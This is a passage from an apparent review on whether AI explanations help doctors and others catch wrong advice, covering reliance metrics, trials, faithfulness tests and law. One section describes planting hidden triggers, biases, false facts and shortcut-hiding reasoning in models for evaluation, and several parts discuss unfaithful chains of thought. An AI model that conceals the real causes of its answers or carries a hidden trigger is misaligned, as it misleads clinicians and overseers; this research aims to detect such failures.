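Several physicians wanted a list of unusual features only after they had formed their own impression. An explanation of the system's advice could follow the same order. The doctor in the surgery case would first record a provisional plan, then see the evidence for and against it and anything unusual about the patient. The system would show its own advice only after that, along with the effect of age measured on counterfactual cases.

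## Testing whether explanations help people decide

An explanation can be faithful and clearly worded without improving a doctor's decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by giving people recommendations with different explanations, or with none, and comparing their decisions.

### Why ratings are a poor guide

Many studies ask participants whether they trust a system or found its explanation helpful. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. A doctor may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or follow its advice without trusting it because the ward is busy. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a doctor's trust or reliance whether the doctor would notice bad advice.

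People can even judge an AI's answers less accurately when they find its explanations helpful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people a model's answers to hard science problems and asked whether each answer was correct. Some participants also saw an argument for each answer. They said 83% of the time that the argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model had written it, given only the question and the answer. Participants who saw the first model's own reasoning called it helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found the reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and their judgments were correct 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and their judgments were correct 66.7% of the time.

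### What to count instead

Over-reliance, error recovery and false trust each have a simple formula, as does agreement with correct advice:

agreement with correct advice = correct recommendations accepted ÷ all correct recommendations

over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

error recovery = wrong recommendations replaced with the right answer ÷ all wrong recommendations

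false trust = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all recommendations accepted

For example, a doctor sees 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct. The doctor accepts 72 of the correct ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. In the 12 cases where the doctor rejects wrong advice, they find the right treatment in 9 and make a different mistake in 3. Agreement is 90% (72 of 80 correct recommendations), over-reliance is 40% (8 of 20 wrong recommendations), error recovery is 45% (9 of 20 wrong recommendations), and false trust is 10% (8 of 80 accepted recommendations).

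False trust depends heavily on how accurate the system is. If only 50 of the 100 recommendations were correct and the doctor accepted the same proportions of correct and incorrect ones, false trust would be 20 ÷ 65, or 31%. A figure from a trial with an unreliable system therefore doesn't apply to a better one, even if people behave the same way.

These measures also count a doctor as over-relying when he or she would have made the same mistake alone. To separate such mistakes from over-reliance, 20 of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide before they saw the advice. Researchers can then count how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to its right one. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice, so the results may not hold in a clinic where the advice is on the screen from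 the start.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that people's scores on such measures depend partly on luck. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and the user 60%, an unsure user should accept its advice, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the user follows whichever judgment is more likely to be right, their own or the system's. This is fairer to the user, but it requires estimating how likely each is to be right in the case at hand.

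They also show why a trial should report the accuracy of the final decisions. Suppose two people always know whether the AI is right, but one solves 80% of problems alone and the other solves 50%. With an AI that is right 10% of the time, they would reach 82% and 55% accuracy, although both rely on it perfectly.

### A trial with exam problems

Palod and colleagues assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five formats. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, which came from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

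Because half the answers were right, the share of wrong answers that people rejected follows from two published figures:

wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy of judgements − right answers accepted

| What participants saw | Accuracy of judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
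| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% | 43.6% |
| Answer and the full reasoning | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% | 41.9% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

The paper also gives a separate count of accepted wrong answers, which implies slightly different rejection rates: 45.8% for the answer alone, 46.0% for the full reasoning and 53.1% for the arguments on both sides.

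Several of the paper's conclusions don't fit these figures. According to its introduction, reasoning and after-the-fact explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues attribute this high false trust to the participants' limited knowledge, but that can't be the whole explanation, since they assigned people to formats at random and the other groups knew no more.

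They also conclude that reasoning can make it harder for people to detect wrong answers, but only the one-sided argument seems to have had this effect, and by just 4 or 5 percentage points. People who saw the full reasoning rejected wrong answers about as often as people who saw none, and they accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers.

Showing arguments for and against an answer looks like the best format, but the evidence for it is thin. Participants accepted 46.9% of wrong answers (45 of 96) in this format and 54.2% (52 of 96) with the answer alone, a difference of seven answers. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, a trial would need about 730 wrong answers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. In one of the paper's regressions, people judged answers more accurately with both arguments than with the answer alone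 (p = 0.032), but a direct comparison of the percentages gives a range from 2.6 points worse to 17 points better.

The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of argument is somewhat stronger. People accepted 58.0% of wrong answers after reading only the case in favour and 46.9% after reading both sides (p = 0.017). This was one of 15 such comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated, but it is a reason not to give doctors a one-sided argument.

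Prior knowledge may also matter. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged the AI most accurately with no explanation (80.0%). Those who could not solve the problem did best with the full reasoning (58.9%), followed closely by the arguments on both sides (56.7%). These groups were small, but most trials recruit people like the second group, while a doctor with a routine case is more like the first.

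### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Explanations may help with one task and not with another. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with science and engineering students. In the first, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a visual pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, but the explanation did not improve it further (48.8%). Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 after the AI's answer and then rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

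In the second experiment, 100 students worked under one of five conditions, and the AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Students without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with it solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference. Students who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.055) or to the puzzles, which Cohen and colleagues selected separately for each condition.

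The third experiment used questions from the admission test for American law schools and had 20 students in each condition. ChatGPT-5 again answered six out of ten correctly.

| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreement with correct advice | Error recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
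| Prediction and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were the only ones to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Their advantage in accuracy is statistically clear, while their advantage in correcting the AI's errors is less certain. The test results reported for the two measures are identical to the last digit, so one may be a copying error.

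When each question has one right answer, the measures combine as follows:

accuracy = AI's accuracy × agreement + (1 − AI's accuracy) × error recovery

The explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over the prediction alone. By this formula, 16 of those points came from accepting more correct advice and 8 from correcting more errors. If students kept agreeing with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and correcting 47.5% of its errors, they would do worse than the AI alone once its accuracy passed about 81%. A hospital with a more accurate system could therefore see no such benefit.

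### Explanations that let the reader check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. In their example, an AI determines whether a maze has a path to the exit. If it draws the path, the user can check it in seconds. If it only lists the features that influenced its answer, the user has to solve the maze or accept the answer without checking it.

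Fok and Weld compared this theory with 29 earlier experimental results. In five, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations allowed verification in all five of these cases and in none of the other 24. In three of those 24, people and the AI together also did better than either alone, but they did so without explanations too. The theory fits all 29 results, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. A stricter test would have other experts classify the explanations before a trial begins.

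The theory fits the contrast between puzzles and law-school questions fairly well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while a description of a visual pattern takes effort to translate back into shapes. The prompts also differed. The model gave reasons for its preferred choice on the puzzles, but wrote a sentence or two about each of the four options on the law-school questions, so a student could compare them. Fok and Weld had similarly conjectured that showing one path would not much help a person find the nearest of a maze's three exits, but showing the shortest path to each exit would.

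It is harder to explain why the expert-written explanations helped much less, since they dealt with the same questions in the same medium. The task alone therefore does not determine whether an explanation works. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their studies differed in the model, the task and the quality of the explanations all at once. The law-school trial also had no group answering without AI, so it doesn't show how much the students improved on what they could do alone.

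*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also cites research showing that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. Many medical recommendations can't be fully verified. If the system advises against surgery because the patient takes a blood thinner, the doctor can confirm the medication in the chart and knows what it means for surgery. If the reason is a high estimated risk for a 72-year-old, the doctor can confirm the age but not whether this patient would survive the operation.

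A failed check is also less useful than a successful one. An invalid path through a maze doesn't prove that no valid path exists, and a doctor who finds a mistake in the rationale still has to work out the right treatment. This may be partly why error recovery is low even where explanations help most.

Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for an isolated decision, since even an argument invented after the system reached its answer can help if the reader can check it. They accept that faithful explanations might help people understand a system better over time. A doctor who uses the same system every week needs that understanding, and trials made up of unrelated problems can't measure it.

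### Whether readers can tell which steps mattered

Even a chain of thought that affects the answer may mislead readers about how it did so. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with 80 graduates. Each question showed part of a model's reasoning on a school mathematics problem, with a target sentence and four earlier sentences marked. Removing only one of the four would have made the model write something different in place of the target. Participants saw how the replacement would begin and had to pick the sentence whose removal would lead to it.

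Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical education nor more time on a question helped. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right for only 40% of those questions. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 20.9%, below chance, on Qwen3's.

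The result seems narrower than the deep gap Levy and colleagues see between how people and models use language. In their published example, a boy runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of a sprint. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that sentence the model would have begun by planning what to calculate. A reader who chose the sentence stating the length of the sprints would be marked wrong, even though the number came from there. Deleting one sentence at a time also misses the effect of facts that the text states twice.

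The test therefore measures whether people can predict how the next sentence depends on earlier wording. A doctor has little use for that skill and needs to know which facts about the patient changed the advice. The evidence on that question is better, since Hong and Roth found that explanations helped people predict a model's answers to related questions. But the sentence-dependence test shows that a reader can't find the influential steps just by looking for the ones that seem important.

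### Trials with clinicians

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Experts can check more of what they read, so explanations might help them more.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 real cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others saw one of three GPT-4 outputs: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

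However, the three formats came from different prompts, and GPT-4's accuracy varied with them. It was right in 80% of cases with the chain of thought, 75% with the plain diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on the list. Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group therefore had more accurate advice as well as more explanation. The difference between the first two formats, a net one case in 20, could account for several of the 7.2 points.

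Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways and got different results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought still had a significant advantage over the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list. The second check leaves out the cases where the AI's help varied most, so it may miss a real effect.

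The figures on wrong advice give little support to the researchers' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the advice that came with a chain of thought and 30.6% of the plain advice. When the advice was a list of diagnoses, they followed the top one 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual patients could have produced these differences. Whether an explanation was correct also had little influence on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis.

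The result for the ranked list is a reason to be cautious about showing alternatives. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rejected more errors when they read arguments on both sides. A ranked list also offers other possibilities, but it gives reasons in favour of each and puts the AI's preference at the top. Doctors may need evidence against a diagnosis more than a longer list of candidates.

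Other research with clinicians is less encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output greatly reduced the benefit, and adding a chain of thought did not restore it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations made them less accurate than they were without AI.

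### Trials with planted errors

A trial needs enough wrong recommendations to measure how people respond to them. A good system may make too few, so researchers can plant some. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

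Barez proposes planting the error inside the model as well. His agenda describes four kinds of defect:

- a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave
- a bias, for example against a demographic group
- a false fact
- reasoning text that hides a shortcut

Experts would then review the model's advice alongside explanations from his proposed procedure. Comparison groups would see either no explanation, a chain of thought alone, or a generic map of influential inputs. He would also compare his system with existing activation decoders and with automatically labelled concepts from sparse autoencoders.

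His main measures are:

error detection rate = planted errors flagged ÷ planted errors shown

false alarm rate = correct recommendations flagged ÷ correct recommendations shown

Barez would also time the experts and test their comprehension. He warns against relying on their satisfaction, because people who know they are in a study may praise an explanation that didn't help them.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate have to be considered together, because an explanation can raise both. Suppose an explanation raises detection from 50% to 70% but raises false alarms from 10% to 30%. If 50 of a hospital's next 1,000 recommendations are wrong, its doctors would catch 35 errors instead of 25, but would flag 285 correct recommendations instead of 95. Whether catching ten more errors is worth 190 more false alarms depends on the harm each does. Noticing a wrong recommendation is also easier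 than choosing the right treatment, so the trial should record what treatment the doctor chose instead.

Testing with planted errors also has weaknesses. People who know that a study is about AI mistakes look for them, and errors are far more common in these trials than doctors would expect from a good product. They made up half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' trial and 40% in Cohen and colleagues' experiments. A bias that researchers added through brief training may also be easier to find and explain than one that arose naturally from training on millions of documents.

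But if researchers plant a defect in the model, they know what caused each error and can confirm it with counterfactual cases. They can therefore tell which explanations are faithful, which they can't do with Dratsch and colleagues' method.

### The missing experiment

The trials by Palod, Cohen, Spitzer and their colleagues compared explanation formats. None varied faithfulness while holding plausibility constant, so they can't show whether a faithful explanation helps people more than an equally plausible unfaithful one. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated answers with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than answers with faithful ones, but that study measured ratings rather than the quality of people's decisions.

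The two properties are hard to separate. In the surgery case, researchers could compare a true rationale that names age with a false one that names anaesthetic risk. Doctors would probably question the first more readily, because a decision based on age sounds unfair. Any difference in how doctors respond might then come from the factor named rather than from whether the rationale is true.

One solution is to train two versions of the system. Version A gives too much weight to age, and version B gives too much weight to mildly reduced kidney function. Both wrongly advise against surgery for old patients with mildly reduced kidney function. For these patients, a rationale based on age is faithful only for version A, and one based on kidney function is faithful only for version B. Each rationale would be written twice, once in fluent medical prose and once with the same claims in clumsy, badly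 ordered sentences. Before the trial, other doctors would rate how convincing each text is.

| | Convincing wording | Unconvincing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Names the factor that this version over-weights, in fluent prose | Names the same factor, in clumsy prose |
| Unfaithful | Names the other version's factor, in fluent prose | Names the other version's factor, in clumsy prose |

A fifth group would see the advice without a rationale. All the doctors would also see correct advice, so that the trial could measure agreement and false alarms.

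Given the same patient, a doctor who sees the same advice and wording will react the same way whichever version produced them. So for a single patient, whether the rationale is true affects the decision only through what the doctor can read in it, as Fok and Weld's argument implies. Any benefit from faithfulness itself has to appear over a series of patients, as the doctor learns when the system goes wrong.

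The trial would therefore need a second stage, with new patients and no rationales. These patients would include old people with healthy kidneys, whom version A would get wrong, and younger people with reduced kidney function, whom version B would get wrong. Doctors who had read faithful rationales should know which patients to check more closely and should correct more of the system's errors, while doctors who had read unfaithful ones would be watching for the wrong problem.

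If convincing wording raised doctors' acceptance of right and wrong advice equally, it would be persuading them without informing them. If faithful rationales did not help doctors recover from errors in the second stage, there would be much less reason to show them to doctors, though auditors and developers would still need them to find and fix the bias.

Such a trial is feasible but large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error recovery from 50% to 60%, each group would need about 385 decisions in which the AI's advice was wrong. With ten such decisions per doctor, that means 39 doctors in each of five groups, or 195 in all, about twice as many as Spitzer and colleagues recruited. The trial would need somewhat more than 195 because decisions by the same doctor tend to resemble each other.

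## What should be reported alongside a rationale

Few hospitals will run a trial of that size, or test a system's rationales at all, so most depend on what the system's supplier or the researchers who developed it choose to report.

### How often researchers rely on untested reasoning

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how often researchers treat a chain of thought as a true account of what a model did. They searched the preprint site arXiv for papers of at least eight pages with "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. They took the 1,000 most recent, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, and had GPT-4o assign each the highest of five levels that applied.

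| Level | What the paper does with the chain of thought | What this might look like for the surgery system | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Makes no claim that it explains anything | "Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy" | 63.1% (L0 and L1 together) |
| L1 | Mentions interpretability only in passing | The abstract calls the system "transparent" | |
| L2 | Shows it to people as an explanation | Doctors read it as the system's reasons | 15.2% |
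| L3 | Uses a method that depends on its being faithful | Developers read it to find out why the advice was wrong | 18.6% |
| L4 | Rests a safety or deployment argument on it | "The system is safe because doctors can see its reasoning" | 3.1% |

GPT-4o was instructed to separate the top two levels from the rest by identifying which claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety argument would have failed. The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers), 38% in autonomous robotics (14 of 37) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13). These samples are small, and the 95% range is roughly 26% to 56% for medicine and 8% to 50% for law and finance. Medical papers therefore probably rely on the reasoning more than average, but 13 papers are too few to tell whether legal and financial papers do.

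The overall figure is also less reliable than it looks. GPT-4o classified each paper using only excerpts, up to 12,000 characters. When a human annotator classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, the two agreed to within one level on 80% of them. GPT-4o placed ten papers in the top two levels that the annotator placed below those levels. If the sample was typical, GPT-4o placed about 22 of the 100 papers in the top two levels, so the annotator disagreed with nearly half of those placements.

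Most of the disagreement came from papers that used the chain of thought as part of a method, for example as a reward signal, without claiming that it explained the model. The annotator counted only explicit claims, while GPT-4o's instructions listed rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of L3. The share of papers that explicitly rely on the chain of thought as an explanation may therefore be closer to one in eight than one in five, unless GPT-4o also missed some.

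Barez and colleagues found no decline in the monthly share of L3 and L4 papers. But their collection ends about a month after Chen and colleagues published their hint tests on reasoning models, so it can't show whether researchers have since become more careful. It also covers only research papers, not commercial products.

### A report for the surgery system

Barez and colleagues propose that anyone who offers a chain of thought as an explanation in a critical field should publish tests of its faithfulness with it. How much testing is needed would depend on the strength of the claim and on how people will use the system. They leave open which tests to run and what results would be good enough, so they provide no form for a supplier to fill in. One for the surgery system might look like this, with invented results:

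| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The rationale names the facts about the patient that most affected the advice. The supplier does not claim that the written steps produced it. |
| Text tested | The summary that doctors see |
| Version | Model, supplier's instructions and settings in use on 1 November 2026 |
| Cases | 300 hernia repairs and 300 other operations on patients over 70; no emergencies |
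| Changed facts | The most influential fact was missing from 6% of rationales for hernia repairs and 27% for patients over 70. In both groups, 11% cited a fact with no measurable effect. |
| Planted note from a colleague | The note changed the advice in 90 cases, after correction for chance. The rationale mentioned it in 36 of them (40%), as judged by two doctors. |
| Changed steps and activations | No tests, because the company that owns the underlying model does not give access |
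| Known omissions | Colleagues' opinions in the record; the supplier's instruction to favour conservative treatment |

The claim determines which tests matter. If the supplier told doctors that they could check the advice by following the written steps, the missing tests would be a serious gap. For the narrower claim in the table, the most relevant test is changing the facts of the case, and the results support the claim much better for hernia repairs than for older patients. An average over both groups would be 16.5%, which would not accurately describe either group.

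The last line would probably be the most useful to a doctor. A doctor who knows that the rationales tend to leave out colleagues' opinions can check the record for one before treating the advice as independent.

The report should also state the number of cases tested, because a small test can't support a strong claim. When testers find no failures in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. A perfect result on 30 cases is compatible with a failure rate of 10%. To claim a rate below 1%, a supplier would need about 300 cases without a failure for each type of patient the claim covers.

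### What the law requires

Four sets of rules already affect what a company must tell people about a recommendation. They differ in which people and decisions they cover, and in whether the explanation must be faithful, intelligible or both.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | Faithful? | Intelligible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit rule | Lender to refused applicant | Yes, for the main reasons | Reasons must be specific |
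| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Company responsible for an automated decision to the person concerned | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the system to the person affected | By implication | Yes |
| FDA's condition for exemption | Software maker to health professional | By implication | Yes |

Regulation B, the US credit rule, addresses faithfulness most directly. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons. It can't just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score, according to the text reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, adds in its official interpretation that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

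A lender also cannot simply tick the closest reason on a standard form. In an example from an appendix to the rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces in a copy last checked in August 2026, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references". A language model might supply this kind of plausible substitute. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

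A lender could gather evidence of compliance by changing facts in a copy of the application and running the system again. If the refusal letter gives low income as the main reason, raising the income should make a refusal less likely. When a loan officer makes the final decision, this tests only the system's part in it, and the letter must also accurately give the officer's own reasons.

European data protection law requires both faithfulness and intelligibility, at least for automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. But the information she received, including her score, showed a very good credit standing, and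 the Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information was "contrary to the facts".

The EU Court of Justice held that the applicant had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. By the same reasoning, a list of numbered neurons would also be insufficient, however faithful it was. The Court also suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is what a counterfactual case measures.

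An official may be better placed than the person who receives such an explanation to test whether it is faithful. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored the woman in the case, so that she could verify her own. That would expose other people's data and possibly trade secrets. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a company that believes the information includes a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then balances the interests.

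This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which can include some decision support. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in 2023 the Court counted a credit score as an automated decision when the company using it "draws strongly" on it. A lender whose staff nearly always follow the score may therefore owe applicants this explanation, even though a person signs the letter. It is less clear whether the same applies to a doctor who nearly always follows a system's advice.

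Article 86 of the EU AI Act fits decision support better, because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output. People significantly harmed by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to high-risk uses listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names credit assessment as one of them. The surgery system would probably count as a medical device, which the Act covers under Annex I, so its patients would not have this right.

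An amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postpones until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify and regulate Annex III systems (Council of the EU, 2026). It leaves Article 86 unchanged, and most of the Act's other rules started on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Article 86 therefore seems to be in force already, but a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use by 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps an old system unchanged might never have to give the explanation Article 86 requires.

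Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually applied", so a bank might argue that it can describe where the score entered the procedure without explaining what produced the score. But a false account of the main elements of the decision could hardly be meaningful. The bank could check those elements by changing the applicant's facts and seeing whether the result changes. It could also check its account of the system's role by recording officers' decisions before and after they see the advice. If the advice often changes their minds, calling it a minor consideration would be misleading.

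The FDA's current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is non-binding, but it interprets the independent-review condition in US law. Software has to meet this condition only to be exempt from medical device regulation, so not every clinical system is bound by it. If software doesn't meet the condition, the FDA regulates it as a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains.

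The condition is mainly about whether a professional can check the advice. A sound textbook argument against surgery would help a doctor do that even if the system had never used it, but it would not be the basis of the recommendation in the ordinary sense. The FDA also expects an account of the software's logic, which is useful only if it is true. Hint tests and counterfactual cases could support that account, but they can't show that doctors are able to review it. The best evidence of that would be a trial that measures error recovery. The trial should reproduce normal working conditions, since an article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider time pressure and the level of automation.

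### Whether testing should be compulsory

None of these four provisions expressly requires a faithfulness test. The Austrian case is a good argument for adding one. The woman could tell something was wrong because a good score didn't fit a refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a false explanation that matched the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The US credit rule and the GDPR already require true reasons, and a company that passes on a language model's rationales without testing them doesn't know whether it is obeying the law.

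Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, maintain that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. Barez and colleagues add that once unfaithful reasoning is widely known, it becomes a foreseeable risk that suppliers have to address. But they also recognise the danger that a supplier will print a warning that its rationales may be unfaithful and then disclaim responsibility for them.

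The first objection is cost. To test the surgery system on 600 cases, changing five facts one at a time and running each version 20 times, a supplier would need 600 × 6 × 20, or 72,000 runs. The computing may be affordable, but a doctor would also have to confirm that the 3,000 altered records make medical sense, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each. Reusing the same records after each update would save most of that labour but make it easier for the supplier to tune the system to them.

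Regulators can also ask for more than developers can provide. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosure requirements in the FDA's 2022 guidance as "virtually impossible to meet" and notes that developers struggled to provide enough information for review without revealing proprietary details. If testing becomes too burdensome, developers may stop showing rationales, which would leave doctors with less to check.

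A pass mark would be hard to justify at present. Young's three scoring methods gave rates from 69.7% to 82.6% for the same rationales. If a regulator required rationales to acknowledge 75% of the hints that changed an answer, these would pass or fail depending on the method, and suppliers would choose the method that gave the highest rate.

The most serious objection to reporting test results beside a rationale seems to be that they may give false assurance. The limited transfer in Hase and Potts's training experiments suggests that a model can learn to disclose the kinds of hint used in a published test and still omit other causes of its answer. A doctor who sees "tested" beside a rationale may then check it less carefully.

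These objections apply more strongly to requiring a minimum score than to requiring suppliers to publish their results. Regulators could require suppliers to report what they claim for a rationale, how they tested that claim and how often it failed. They could also keep some test cases secret so that nobody can train on them. Credit is the sensible place to begin because an application contains relatively few facts, altering one is easy, and lenders already have to give true reasons. In medicine, a supplier that had run no tests could still show its rationales if it labelled them as arguments for the advice, not as the reasons the system gave it.
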